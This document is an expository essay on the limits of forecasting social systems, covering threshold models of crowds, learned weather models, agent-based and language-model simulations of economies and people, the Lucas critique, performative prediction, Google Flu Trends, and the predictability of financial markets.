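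These results support the information argument, not the computation argument. Anyone with the list of thresholds could work out the outcome by hand in at most 100 rounds. But people don't announce their thresholds, and may not know them beforehand.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, argue that the model is so fragile partly because its people never join below their threshold and always join once it is reached. Someone with a threshold of 2 never joins a lone rioter, however long they watch. Macy and Evtushenko instead made the chance of joining rise smoothly as the number of rioters approaches and passes the threshold. On one of their curves, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has a 45% chance of joining at each step, so the missing threshold no longer stops the riot. People on this curve depart from Granovetter's fixed rule only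 about 3% of the time on average, yet most of the unpredictability disappeared, especially in larger groups.

In this simulation, individuals' errors fill the gaps that would otherwise decide the outcome, so erratic individuals, surprisingly, do not make an erratic crowd. The same errors can also start a riot in a crowd with no natural instigator, which Macy and Evtushenko suggest may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. But Granovetter did not test his model on real crowds, and Macy and Evtushenko's reply is also a simulation. We still don't know how often real crowds are close enough to a tipping point for one person to matter.

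### What weather forecasters have that social forecasters lack

Forecasters can predict the weather without modelling each of the atmosphere's roughly $10^{44}$ molecules, because temperature and pressure are averages over so many molecules that their individual motions cancel out almost perfectly. For decades, forecasters have divided the atmosphere into a grid and used the equations of physics to calculate how these averages change. Learned models now predict these changes without being given the equations.

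Their training data come mostly from reanalysis, in which meteorologists reconstruct the past atmosphere by combining old observations with a physics-based model that fills in the gaps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces the best-known reconstruction, ERA5, which covers every hour since 1940 on a grid with points about 31 km apart. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Rémi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Running it 40 times, feeding each prediction back in, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It was more accurate than ECMWF's main physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

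In February 2025, ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into daily operation alongside its physics-based model. ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. In July 2025 it added a version that makes many forecasts at once, to show the range of possible outcomes. But it still uses its physics-based system to turn each day's observations into the starting conditions that AIFS needs.

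Learned models do worse on unprecedented weather. In a 2025 study, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from a model's training data, and the model then failed to forecast category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model had some success at forecasting them there, because its training data included similar ones elsewhere. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that ECMWF's physics-based model was consistently more accurate than several learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. If the same holds for economies, a learned model might predict a country's first banking crisis from crises abroad, but not a crisis worse than any in its training data.

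Researchers usually estimate that day-to-day weather cannot be forecast much beyond two weeks. The chaos formula sets no such limit, because each doubling of precision adds the same extra time. But in the atmosphere, errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storms. Lorenz showed in 1969 that observing ever smaller features may therefore extend forecasts by less and less. Under a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the size of the smallest feature observed adds about 63% as much time as the previous halving, so even endless halvings would add only 2.7 times as much time as the first. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes by up to five days, and that further improvements would add little.

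Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) have challenged the two-week limit. They adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts fitted the weather that followed, and got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. But they had to know the outcome to make these adjustments. The new starting conditions improved a different learned model's forecasts much less, so part of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's own errors. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that a learned weather model did not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors, so such models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

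Social forecasters have much worse data than weather forecasters. Old weather data remain useful because air obeyed the same physical laws in 1979 as in 2017, but voters and traders change how they respond to the same events. Satellites, balloons and ground stations observe the atmosphere throughout the day, whereas statisticians estimate a country's economic output once a quarter, publish the estimate weeks later, and then revise it.

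The biggest difference between weather and social systems may be how often situations repeat. GraphCast's training years contain about 57,000 six-hourly states of the weather, each with about a million grid points where the same physics applies. Official quarterly figures for American output begin in 1947, so there are only about 320. The United States has held 20 presidential elections since 1948.

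### Building an economy from its members

There may be few whole economies to learn from, but governments hold records on millions of households and firms. Agent-based models use such records to simulate individual actors who follow set rules, then add up what they do. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of Austria with about 8.9 million simulated people, plus firms in more than 60 industries, a government and a banking sector.

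The agents follow rules of thumb. Households, for example, spend a fixed share of their expected income. Agents forecast growth and inflation with an AR(1) rule, which extrapolates the next value of a series from its latest value alone. Poledna and colleagues set the model to match Austria's economy in each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019. From each quarter, they ran 500 simulations of up to three years ahead, averaged them, and compared the average with what happened.

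Poledna and colleagues compared their model with several that contain no individual people. The simplest was an AR(1) model of the whole economy. A VAR model predicts each of eight economic series from the latest values of all eight, and a VECM is a VAR that also pulls the series back towards their usual long-run relations. The DSGE model, a type that central banks often use, derives the economy's path from the decisions of idealised households and firms. The models' errors in predicting GDP one year ahead can be calculated from the figures that Poledna and colleagues report.

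| Model | Typical (root mean squared) error in GDP one year ahead, % |
|---|---|
| VECM | 0.77 |
| AR(1) | 1.26 |
| Agent-based model | 1.33 |
| DSGE | 1.36 |
| VAR | 1.78 |

Poledna and colleagues fairly describe their agent-based model as the first of its kind that can compete with standard ones. But simulating 8.9 million people did no better than an AR(1) model, which extrapolates from only the latest value. The agent-based model's error was 26% below the VAR's and 5.5% above the AR(1)'s, and neither difference was statistically significant. The simulated people expect the economy to follow an AR(1) rule, which may be one reason the simulated economy behaves so much like one. The test was also easier than real forecasting because it used revised data, including tables of trade between industries that Austria publishes four or five years late.

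Poledna and colleagues also tested the models after giving them the actual later values of exports, imports and government spending. The agent-based model's one-year error fell from 1.33% to 0.76%, and the AR(1) model's fell from 1.26% to 0.82%. Knowing these three totals helped far more than simulating millions of people. Part of the improvement arises because GDP is calculated from all three, but exports also reflect conditions in the rest of Europe that affect most Austrian firms at once. In the voter example, one piece of shared news similarly removed nearly all the error.

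The detailed model had a mixed record in predicting individual sectors. One year ahead, its error was 8.5% lower than the VAR's for construction but about two and a half times as large for real estate.

Better rules may help more than extra agents. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) used only one agent for every 1,000 real people or firms. It added a housing market, let firms plan further ahead, and used neural networks to find the values of seven important parameters that best fitted past data. The model made three-year forecasts for 38 countries from 20 starting dates. In 33 of the countries, it had lower errors than both an AR(1) model and Poledna and colleagues' model on all five quantities examined, including GDP and inflation. This preprint is stronger evidence than a test on Austria alone,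 but the 38 tests are not independent because the countries' economies rise and fall together.

*The Free-Market Algorithm* (2026), another preprint, describes a model that uses even less information. It takes one year's table of what each industry buys from the others, simulates trade between firms, and forecasts the next year's GDP. Over nine years in Austria, its average error was 1.22 percentage points, against 0.91 for the best professional forecaster. Without the crisis years, its error was slightly lower than the forecaster's, 0.42 against 0.48. But nobody can know in advance which years to exclude, and nine forecasts for one country are too few to support a firm conclusion.

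Agent-based models should have an advantage in forecasting crises, because they can represent one firm's failure dragging down others. Hommes and Poledna (2026) report in *Forecasting economic crises* that a euro-area version beats its benchmarks and predicts the start of the Great Recession without any outside shock. This would be a real achievement if it holds up. However, they built the model long after 2008, when they already knew which crisis it had to produce, so forecasting the next one would be much better evidence.

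Bouchaud, in *To make sense of complex systems, send in the agents*, thinks precise forecasts are the wrong goal. Even when researchers know every rule of a model, a slight change in a parameter can tip it into a different state, as in Granovetter's crowd. The probability of a rare event can be exponentially sensitive to the parameters, so nobody can know it in practice. He recommends using agent-based models to generate scenarios, including crises nobody would have imagined, and studying the feedback loops that lead to them. He argues that surprises are often due to a lack of imagination rather than to anything inherently unforeseeable.

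This is sensible advice for someone testing whether a bank could survive a crash. But a regulator deciding how much capital banks should hold needs some idea of which scenarios are likely. A list of scenarios without probabilities also can't be given a Brier score, so it is hard to tell whether one modeller's scenarios are better than another's.

### Language models in place of people

Researchers have to write the rules that ordinary agents follow, and they may write them badly. Language models can supply the behaviour instead, because much of the text they learn from is by and about people. The best-known early attempt is *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 characters, each run by a language model. The characters recorded their experiences, drew conclusions from them and made plans. They talked to each other, passed on news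 and organised group activities. Researchers have since built much larger simulations, including societies of up to a million agents covered in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Believable characters don't necessarily behave like a real population. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and other colleagues tested this by interviewing 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They then built an agent for each person by having a language model answer questions as that person, using the interview transcript. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the agents matched about 69% of people's answers, while the participants matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues therefore describe the agents as 85% as accurate as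 the participants were at repeating their own answers.

By comparison, agents given only a person's age, sex, race and political views reached 71%. On economic games, where people decided how to share or invest money, the score of the agents built from interviews fell to 66% on a comparable measure.

A model can match people's answers at a high rate without being able to tell individuals apart. If 80% of people agree with some statement, an agent that always agrees will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about anyone. Correlation is a stricter test because it measures whether people who score above average have agents that also score above average. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies with simulated "twins" of real people, built from each person's answers to about 500 earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people and their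 twins averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

Language models predict averages better than they predict individuals. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments, in which researchers show different groups different messages and compare their answers. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones. The correlation was no lower for unpublished experiments, which the model could not have seen in training. As with the voters, errors about individuals can cancel out in an average.

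Choices that depend on what other people will choose seem harder to simulate, and a simulated market or election consists largely of such choices. Yuan Gao and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 dollars. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets a 20-dollar bonus. A player's best choice depends on how far ahead they expect the other to think. Almost none of the models and methods Gao and colleagues tried reproduced the spread of choices real people make.

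The lack of variety that Peng and colleagues found could make a simulation wrong even when its agents are right on average. In Granovetter's crowd with an average threshold of 25, agents with the right average but a standard deviation of 10 instead of 13 would stay peaceful while the real crowd rioted. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warned that the behaviour of language-model agents may become more uniform in long simulations. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a small bias can still build up over a long run.

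Agents that run on one language model share its errors, and averaging over more agents doesn't remove those errors. If the model makes every agent slightly too willing to trust a government announcement, a simulation of a million agents will give a precise estimate of trust that is too high.

Predicting how a society develops therefore needs a separate test from matching survey answers. *Economic World Model* (2026) makes this distinction for simulated economies. Researchers can compare the actions of simulated individuals and groups with records of what real ones did, but they can't directly observe the rule by which a whole economy changes from one state to the next, so they have to test the model's version of that rule through its forecasts. In one test, the model starts from a single date and runs without correction, so its errors accumulate. In another, researchers reset it to the observed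 state at a series of dates and forecast again from each one. They can also simulate a new policy, but if nobody has tried it, they can judge only whether the simulated response makes economic sense.

Simulations can be useful without passing such tests. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes an emergency-planning simulation of about 13,000 people at a university graduation ceremony. Each agent has a position in the stadium, has friends or relatives nearby, and may have a disability that affects how it moves. Planners can use the simulation to look for problems they had overlooked, such as families who stop to find one another, without believing that it predicts what this year's crowd will do. Bouchaud recommends using simulations in much this way.

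When the agents are language models, tests on past events have another weakness as a measure of predictive ability. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* points out that the agents may replay real events from their training data. A language model that simulates the United States in early 2008 has been trained on accounts of the crash later that year, and its simulated bankers may panic for that reason alone. This is called look-ahead bias, and telling the agents to ignore later events is unlikely to remove it. A fair test has to use events from after the model's training data end, which leaves only a short stretch of history.

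## Do patterns learned from the past survive when people respond to them?

Economists simulated untried policies long before language models existed. By the early 1970s, they had fitted large systems of equations to post-war data and used them to advise on taxes and inflation. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these simulations could provide no useful information about a new policy's effects, however well the equations had forecast the economy so far.

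### The Lucas critique

In such a model, next year's economy depends on this year's economy, government policy, chance, and parameters that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a new policy, they change the policy in the equations and keep the same parameters. But the parameters describe how households and firms behave, which depends partly on what they expect the government to do. If a new policy changes those expectations, the old parameters no longer apply.

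One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how taxes affect investment using a model that treated every tax change as permanent. But governments often use such credits to fight recessions, so firms expect the credits to end and have a reason to buy equipment before then.

Lucas assumed that capital costs firms 14% a year and that equipment wears out at 15% a year, so using a $100 machine for a year costs $14 + $15 = $29. A 10% government credit would cut the machine's price to $90. If firms expected the credit to be permanent, they would expect machines to cost $90 next year too, so the annual cost would fall by $2.90, or 10%, to $26.10.

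Suppose instead that the credit lasts for one year on average and then is unavailable for five. A firm that buys a machine in a credit year pays $90, plus $12.60 for capital. A year later the worn machine is worth $85, because new machines cost $100 again, so the firm's cost for the year is only $17.60. In a year without the credit, the cost is $30.70, slightly above $29, because the credit may return the next year and reduce the value of used machines. Switching the credit on saves the firm $13.10, about 4.5 times as much as in the permanent case, and in Lucas's model investment rises in proportion. If the credit were available every other year, the ratio would be about 7. Lucas thought that realistic delays in investment would reduce the 4.5 somewhat. Economists could not have learned of the difference between temporary and permanent credits from any amount of data collected while credits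 were permanent.

His other famous example is inflation. In past data, output was higher when prices rose faster, and the major models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas explained the pattern by supposing that sellers see the price of their own product rise but can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices have gone up. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of individual prices around the general price level, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general level around what people expected, sellers treat a share

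$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

of an unexpected price rise as real demand for their product. When the two variances are equal, the share is a half. If a new policy triples $\sigma^2$, it drops to a quarter, and a model fitted to the old data will predict twice the true response. If the policy produces a steady inflation rate that everybody expects, there is no surprise, and output does not rise at all.

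Lucas considered his conclusion "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. Forecasters already coped with drifting parameters by refitting their equations often, largely ignoring data from before 1947, and lowering an equation's predictions if they had recently been too high. These adjustments work as long as behaviour changes slowly, but they fail when a policy changes it at once, as an explicitly temporary income tax surcharge would.

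He also thought economists could still forecast the effects of a policy by estimating how people's behaviour varies with the policy rule they live under. He thought this was possible for rules that people know and understand, but not for a string of unannounced decisions. A learned model might pick up such a relationship from data on many countries with different rules. A century of data from a country that never changed its rule would not be enough, because it would contain only one example.

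### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People respond to forecasts as well as to policies. The philosopher Karl Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the legend in which a prophecy leads people to take the steps that fulfil it. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making depositors withdraw their money. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it thinks is likely to default, which makes default more likely.

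Whole markets can move towards a model in the same way. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a 2003 study by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo of the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options (contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price). They concluded that the formula "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. If so, testing the formula on later prices would overstate how well it described the market before anybody used it.

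Other forecasts become wrong because people act on them. Drivers who hear that a route is the fastest may all take it and cause a jam, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, and traders can weaken a profitable pattern in share prices by trading on it once it is published. The economist W. Brian Arthur described an extreme case in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go, and the bar is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. No attendance forecast that everybody believes can be right, because all 100 people go if the forecast is below 60 and nobody goes if it is 60 or more.

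Arthur then simulated people who each had several rules of thumb for predicting attendance, such as expecting the same number as last week, and who followed whichever rule had recently been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged about 60, so someone who privately predicted 60 every week would have been right on average. The bar stayed reasonably full because people used different rules. If they had all followed one model, attendance would have swung between 0 and 100.

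### When a public forecast can be right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate public economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, answered him by proving that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it.

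Suppose turnout in an election depends on the turnout forecast that voters read:

$$\text{turnout} = 0.40 + 0.30 \times \text{forecast}.$$

If publishing a forecast $F$ produces a turnout of $0.40 + 0.30F$, a forecast of 50% is wrong because turnout will be 55%. The forecast matches turnout only when $F = 0.40 + 0.30F$, which gives $F = 0.40/0.70$, or about 57.1%.

Some forecast of turnout will match the turnout it produces as long as turnout changes continuously with the forecast, even if the relationship isn't a straight line. Turnout can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some point in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to several quantities at once. The theorem doesn't apply to El Farol because attendance there doesn't change continuously with the forecast. It falls from 100 to 0 as the forecast rises from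 59 to 60, so it never equals the forecast.

The theorem does not show how to find the right number. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster has to know how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast. If the response in the turnout example is only half as strong as expected (0.15 instead of 0.30), a forecast of 57.1% produces a turnout of 48.6%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied economies with uncertainty and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved cases, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

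There may also be several correct forecasts. Depositors who trust a forecaster may leave their money in the bank if she predicts calm and withdraw it if she predicts a run, so she will be right either way. Palacio-Vera models people who copy what they expect others to do, like these depositors, and people who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam. If everyone copies and fully believes the forecast, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private one was possible. The forecaster is then choosing the outcome more than predicting it. If enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how many people believe her. This result is more encouraging for forecasters, but it comes from a model, not from observed crowds.

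### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will respond could publish a forecast, see what happens, and use the result as the next forecast. In the turnout example, a forecast of 50% leads to turnout of 55%. Publishing 55% next leads to 56.5%, then 56.95%, and so on towards 57.1%, with the error shrinking by 70% each time. This method would fail if turnout were 1.10 − 1.20 × the forecast. The correct forecast would be 50%, but publishing 55% would lead to 44%, then 57.2%, with each error larger than the last.

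Perdomo and colleagues generalised this to learned models. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data that people produce once the model is in use. Retraining fits the next model to the data that the current one has produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right],$$

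where $\ell$ is the penalty for the model's error on a data point $Z$. A model is stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for a penalty with suitable curvature, retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the population, the most the data distribution can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The minimum curvature of the penalty, $\gamma$, measures how firmly the data determine the best parameters, and $\beta$ is the maximum rate at which the slope of the penalty can change as the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. With squared error in the turnout example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the condition is that $\varepsilon$ is less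 than 1. The value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.30 in the version that converges and 1.20 in the version that doesn't.

A stable model need not be the most accurate one. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event's probability depends on a known feature of the case and also rises with the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast is 75%, the event happens 75% of the time, and the expected Brier score is 0.1875. But a forecaster who says 83.3% raises the probability to 76.7% and gets a slightly better score of 0.1833. Her forecast is further from the true probability, but her score improves because the outcome is easier to predict. The Brier score normally rewards honest forecasts, but it may not when the forecast affects the event. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also discusses this problem. If forecasts have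 a strong enough effect, someone paid only for accuracy may earn more by predicting that a shaky bank will fail, and so causing it to fail, than by giving honest odds.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the population's sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, is small. They also simulated loan applicants who changed details such as their number of open credit lines to look more creditworthy. They used real credit records but had to invent the applicants' reactions. Checking whether $\varepsilon$ is small enough in an election or a market requires measuring how people respond there.

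Their framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same response. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the response also depend on the population's current state, because some groups learn about a new model sooner than others. It gives conditions under which retraining still converges. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports similar results for several models that are retrained at once and affect each other's data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that most of this research looks for stable models because finding the best one requires much stricter conditions.

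Perdomo showed in 2025 that a forecaster can make calibrated forecasts by randomising, even when outcomes don't vary continuously with the forecast. Calibrated roughly means that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. She publishes forecasts, corrects her rule after each outcome, and finally picks at random from all the rules she has used. At El Farol, she could announce 59 in 60% of weeks and 60 in the rest. Attendance would be 100 when she announced 59 and 0 when she announced 60. It would average 60, close to her average forecast, but each week's forecast would be off by 41 or 60 people.

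Perdomo makes the same criticism of his own result, showing that perfectly calibrated forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. If an event takes on whatever probability a forecaster publishes, she can be perfectly calibrated by always saying 50%. Her Brier score would be 0.25, but she could have scored zero by saying 0% or 100%. The method also needs many comparable outcomes, because the guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. A hospital can collect enough cases to predict heart disease this way, but presidential elections are too rare.

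*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea to any continual updating method whose average penalty approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Such methods converge to stability however the population responds. The guarantee holds only if a random mixture of models counts as stable, since no single model is stable at El Farol. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related stability results for retrained language models. Earlier work found that models trained repeatedly on generated text can lose much of the variety in the original data.

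A forecaster might also misjudge her own accuracy. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider an app that learns from its existing users and then makes predictions about new ones. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicts while new users do the opposite, so its past record looks excellent even though its forecasts for new users are wrong. They also found that the more a model's predictions change people's behaviour, the less one can learn from its data about people it has not yet influenced.

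### Google Flu Trends

Learned patterns can also change when hardly anybody is reacting to the model. From 2008, Google Flu Trends used search queries to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The first version used 45 queries whose frequency had matched official figures in the past. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two to publish those figures, so accurate estimates would have given doctors an earlier warning.

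Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic in the United States (*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*). Google retrained the model that September with data from the start of the pandemic, and it did better on the second wave (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). It then put the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that its estimates were more than double the CDC's. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that the problem extended beyond that winter. They reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 (quoted in BuzzFeed News, *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?*).

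*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) compared Google's estimates for six flu seasons with the CDC's final figures. Google's typical (root mean squared) error was between 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points of doctor visits in five of the seasons, but 2.4 points in 2012–13. The CDC's own preliminary figures had typical errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points in every season, although they came out later than Google's.

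Kandula and Shaman then corrected Google's estimates with a small learned model that they kept refitting on recent CDC figures and Google estimates. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. Adding the corrected estimates to CDC data also improved forecasts one to four weeks ahead in all but two regions. So the searches were still informative, but the old formula for turning them into flu rates had become inaccurate. Lazer and colleagues had likewise concluded that recalibrating regularly and using slightly old CDC data would have fixed most of the problem.

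An even simpler method also beat the original model. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) forecast this week's share of flu visits by repeating the most recent figure available. This was more accurate than the model built on big data because the figure was up to date. But this method can never predict when an outbreak will begin, and Kandula and Shaman's results suggest that combining big data with recent figures works better than using either alone.

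The drift in Google Flu Trends probably had little to do with people reacting to its estimates. Healthy people may search for flu symptoms after seeing a news report, and a change to the search engine can alter what everyone types. The case is therefore good evidence of distribution shift but weak evidence that forecasts become wrong because people respond to them. It was also easy to correct because the true figures were available within weeks. Models of political instability also become less accurate over time, and a forecaster who predicts events five years ahead has to wait five years to learn that a relationship has changed.

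### Popper on knowledge that nobody has yet

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that no method could predict the long-run course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow. Someone who could describe next century's physics in full today would already have that physics. Popper added that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, could predict its own future results by scientific methods.

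Popper's argument is strong against anyone who claims to know in detail where history is heading. It also applies to larger models, because their training data can't include discoveries that nobody has made. But Popper meant to rule out only predictions of developments that new knowledge might influence. He accepted that economists could test a theory by predicting what would happen under certain conditions.

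It doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts either. Someone can give a 20% chance that mathematicians will prove a conjecture by 2040 without knowing the proof. The pace of progress can also be more predictable than its content. For decades, engineers expected the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, and it roughly did, although nobody in 1975 could have described how factories would make the chips of 2005.

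To assign a probability to an outcome, a forecaster must think of it, or at least leave room for something unforeseen. In 1937, an analyst could sensibly estimate the chance of a war between the United States and Japan, but she would have had little basis for estimating the chance that an atomic bomb would end it, because scientists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938.

Popper's argument is usually weaker over short horizons, because most discoveries take years to affect an economy. But how much new knowledge matters also depends on what is being predicted. Demographers can estimate fairly well how many 60-year-olds will be alive in 2060, because all of them have already been born. A drug company's share price next month, however, may depend almost entirely on a trial result that nobody has seen yet.

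## How well do learned models predict financial markets?

Traders who expect the drug to work buy the company's shares before the trial result, and their buying raises the price until the shares are no longer cheap. If everybody expected a $100 share to reach $110 next week, it would trade at close to $110 today, leaving little rise to predict. Economists call a market efficient if its prices already reflect the available information. Price changes in such a market come from news that nobody could have worked out from that information.

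Daniel Bloch gives a different reason for pessimism in *Why AI will never predict financial markets*. He argues that machine learning cannot predict price movements because human behaviour fluctuates and the economy shifts. But if competition between traders is the main obstacle, we can learn little from poor forecasts of share prices about whether human behaviour is predictable.

### How much predictability competition leaves

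Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, pointed out a contradiction in the idea of a perfectly efficient market. If prices reflected everything that research could discover, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would no longer reflect that information. Grossman and Stiglitz proposed that markets instead settle at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", with prices predictable enough to cover the cost of research.

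In their model, a share's payoff has one part that traders can learn by paying a cost $c$ and another that nobody can learn. Uninformed traders try to infer from the price what the informed ones know, but random changes in the supply of shares also move the price and hide some of it. Traders buy information until the informed and the uninformed are equally well off. It follows from the model's equations that an informed trader's forecast then has an R² of

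$$R^2 = 1 - e^{-2ac},$$

measured against the best forecast from the price alone, where $a$ is the trader's aversion to risk. For a trader with a fairly typical aversion (a relative risk aversion of 2), $ac$ is twice the share of her wealth that she spends on information. If she spends 0.25% of her wealth, the R² is about 1%. If cheaper computing cut that cost to a tenth, the R² would fall to about 0.1%.

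Better forecasting technology can make prices harder to predict, because other traders have it too. A low R² may mean only that rival forecasters' trades have already moved prices to reflect what they can predict. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, more random trading doesn't raise the R² either, because it attracts just enough extra informed traders to offset the effect. The model is a simple market with one risky asset, and Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove their conclusions more generally.

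Some predictable returns may also be a reward for risk. In a recession, when many people fear for their jobs, investors may hold shares only if they expect a higher return than usual. A forecaster could predict that higher return. Competition would not remove it, because earning it means holding shares when other people least want to.

### Why volatility is easier to predict

Volatility, the size of price swings, can remain predictable even when everybody has the same forecast. Suppose traders know that a $100 share will be worth either $90 or $110 next week, with equal chances. This gives them no reason to buy or sell it, so the price stays at $100 and the forecast stays true. Traders can bet on volatility with options, which cost more when people expect large swings. Competition removes the easy profit from those bets without preventing the swings.

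Large price swings also tend to follow large price swings. Torben Andersen and Tim Bollerslev (1998) tested a simple volatility model on two exchange rates. Its forecasts explained only a few percent of the variation when they measured each day's volatility by the square of that day's return. The same forecasts explained roughly 40 to 50% when they measured volatility more precisely, using returns from every five minutes. Kim Christensen, Mathias Siggaard and Bezirgen Veliyev (2023) found that machine learning improved on standard volatility models for large American companies, especially at longer horizons.

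The same traders produce both returns and volatility, so the complexity of their behaviour can't by itself explain why returns are much harder to predict than volatility.

### The record on returns

In 2008, Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal tested the variables that economists had proposed for predicting how much more American stocks would return than safe government debt. These included interest rates, inflation and the ratio of dividends to prices. At each date, they fitted a regression to earlier data only and compared its forecast with the average past return. Most of the regressions had predicted poorly for 30 years and would not have helped an investor to time the market.

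Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov repeated the original study with data to the end of 2021, adding 29 variables from papers published since. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significantly related to returns, even in the data used to fit them. Half of the rest performed poorly out of sample. A few did reasonably well.

John Campbell and Samuel Thompson (2008) were more optimistic. They ruled out regressions that made no economic sense, such as those predicting that shares would return less than safe debt, and got small positive R² values. They also showed that a tiny R² can be worth a lot of money. An investor's Sharpe ratio, $S$, is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility of that return. If $\gamma$ is the investor's risk aversion, the average extra return on the best portfolio without a forecast is $S^2/\gamma$. With a forecast, it is

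$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2+R^2}{1-R^2}.$$

One of their forecasts had a monthly R² of 0.43%, while the market's squared monthly Sharpe ratio was about 1.2%. According to the formula, using the forecast raises the average excess return by 36%, or about 1.7 percentage points a year for an investor with a risk aversion of 3. Some of the gain comes from taking more risk when the forecast is favourable, and the Sharpe ratio rises by only about 17%. The calculation also ignores trading costs and assumes that the investor knows how far to trust the forecast.

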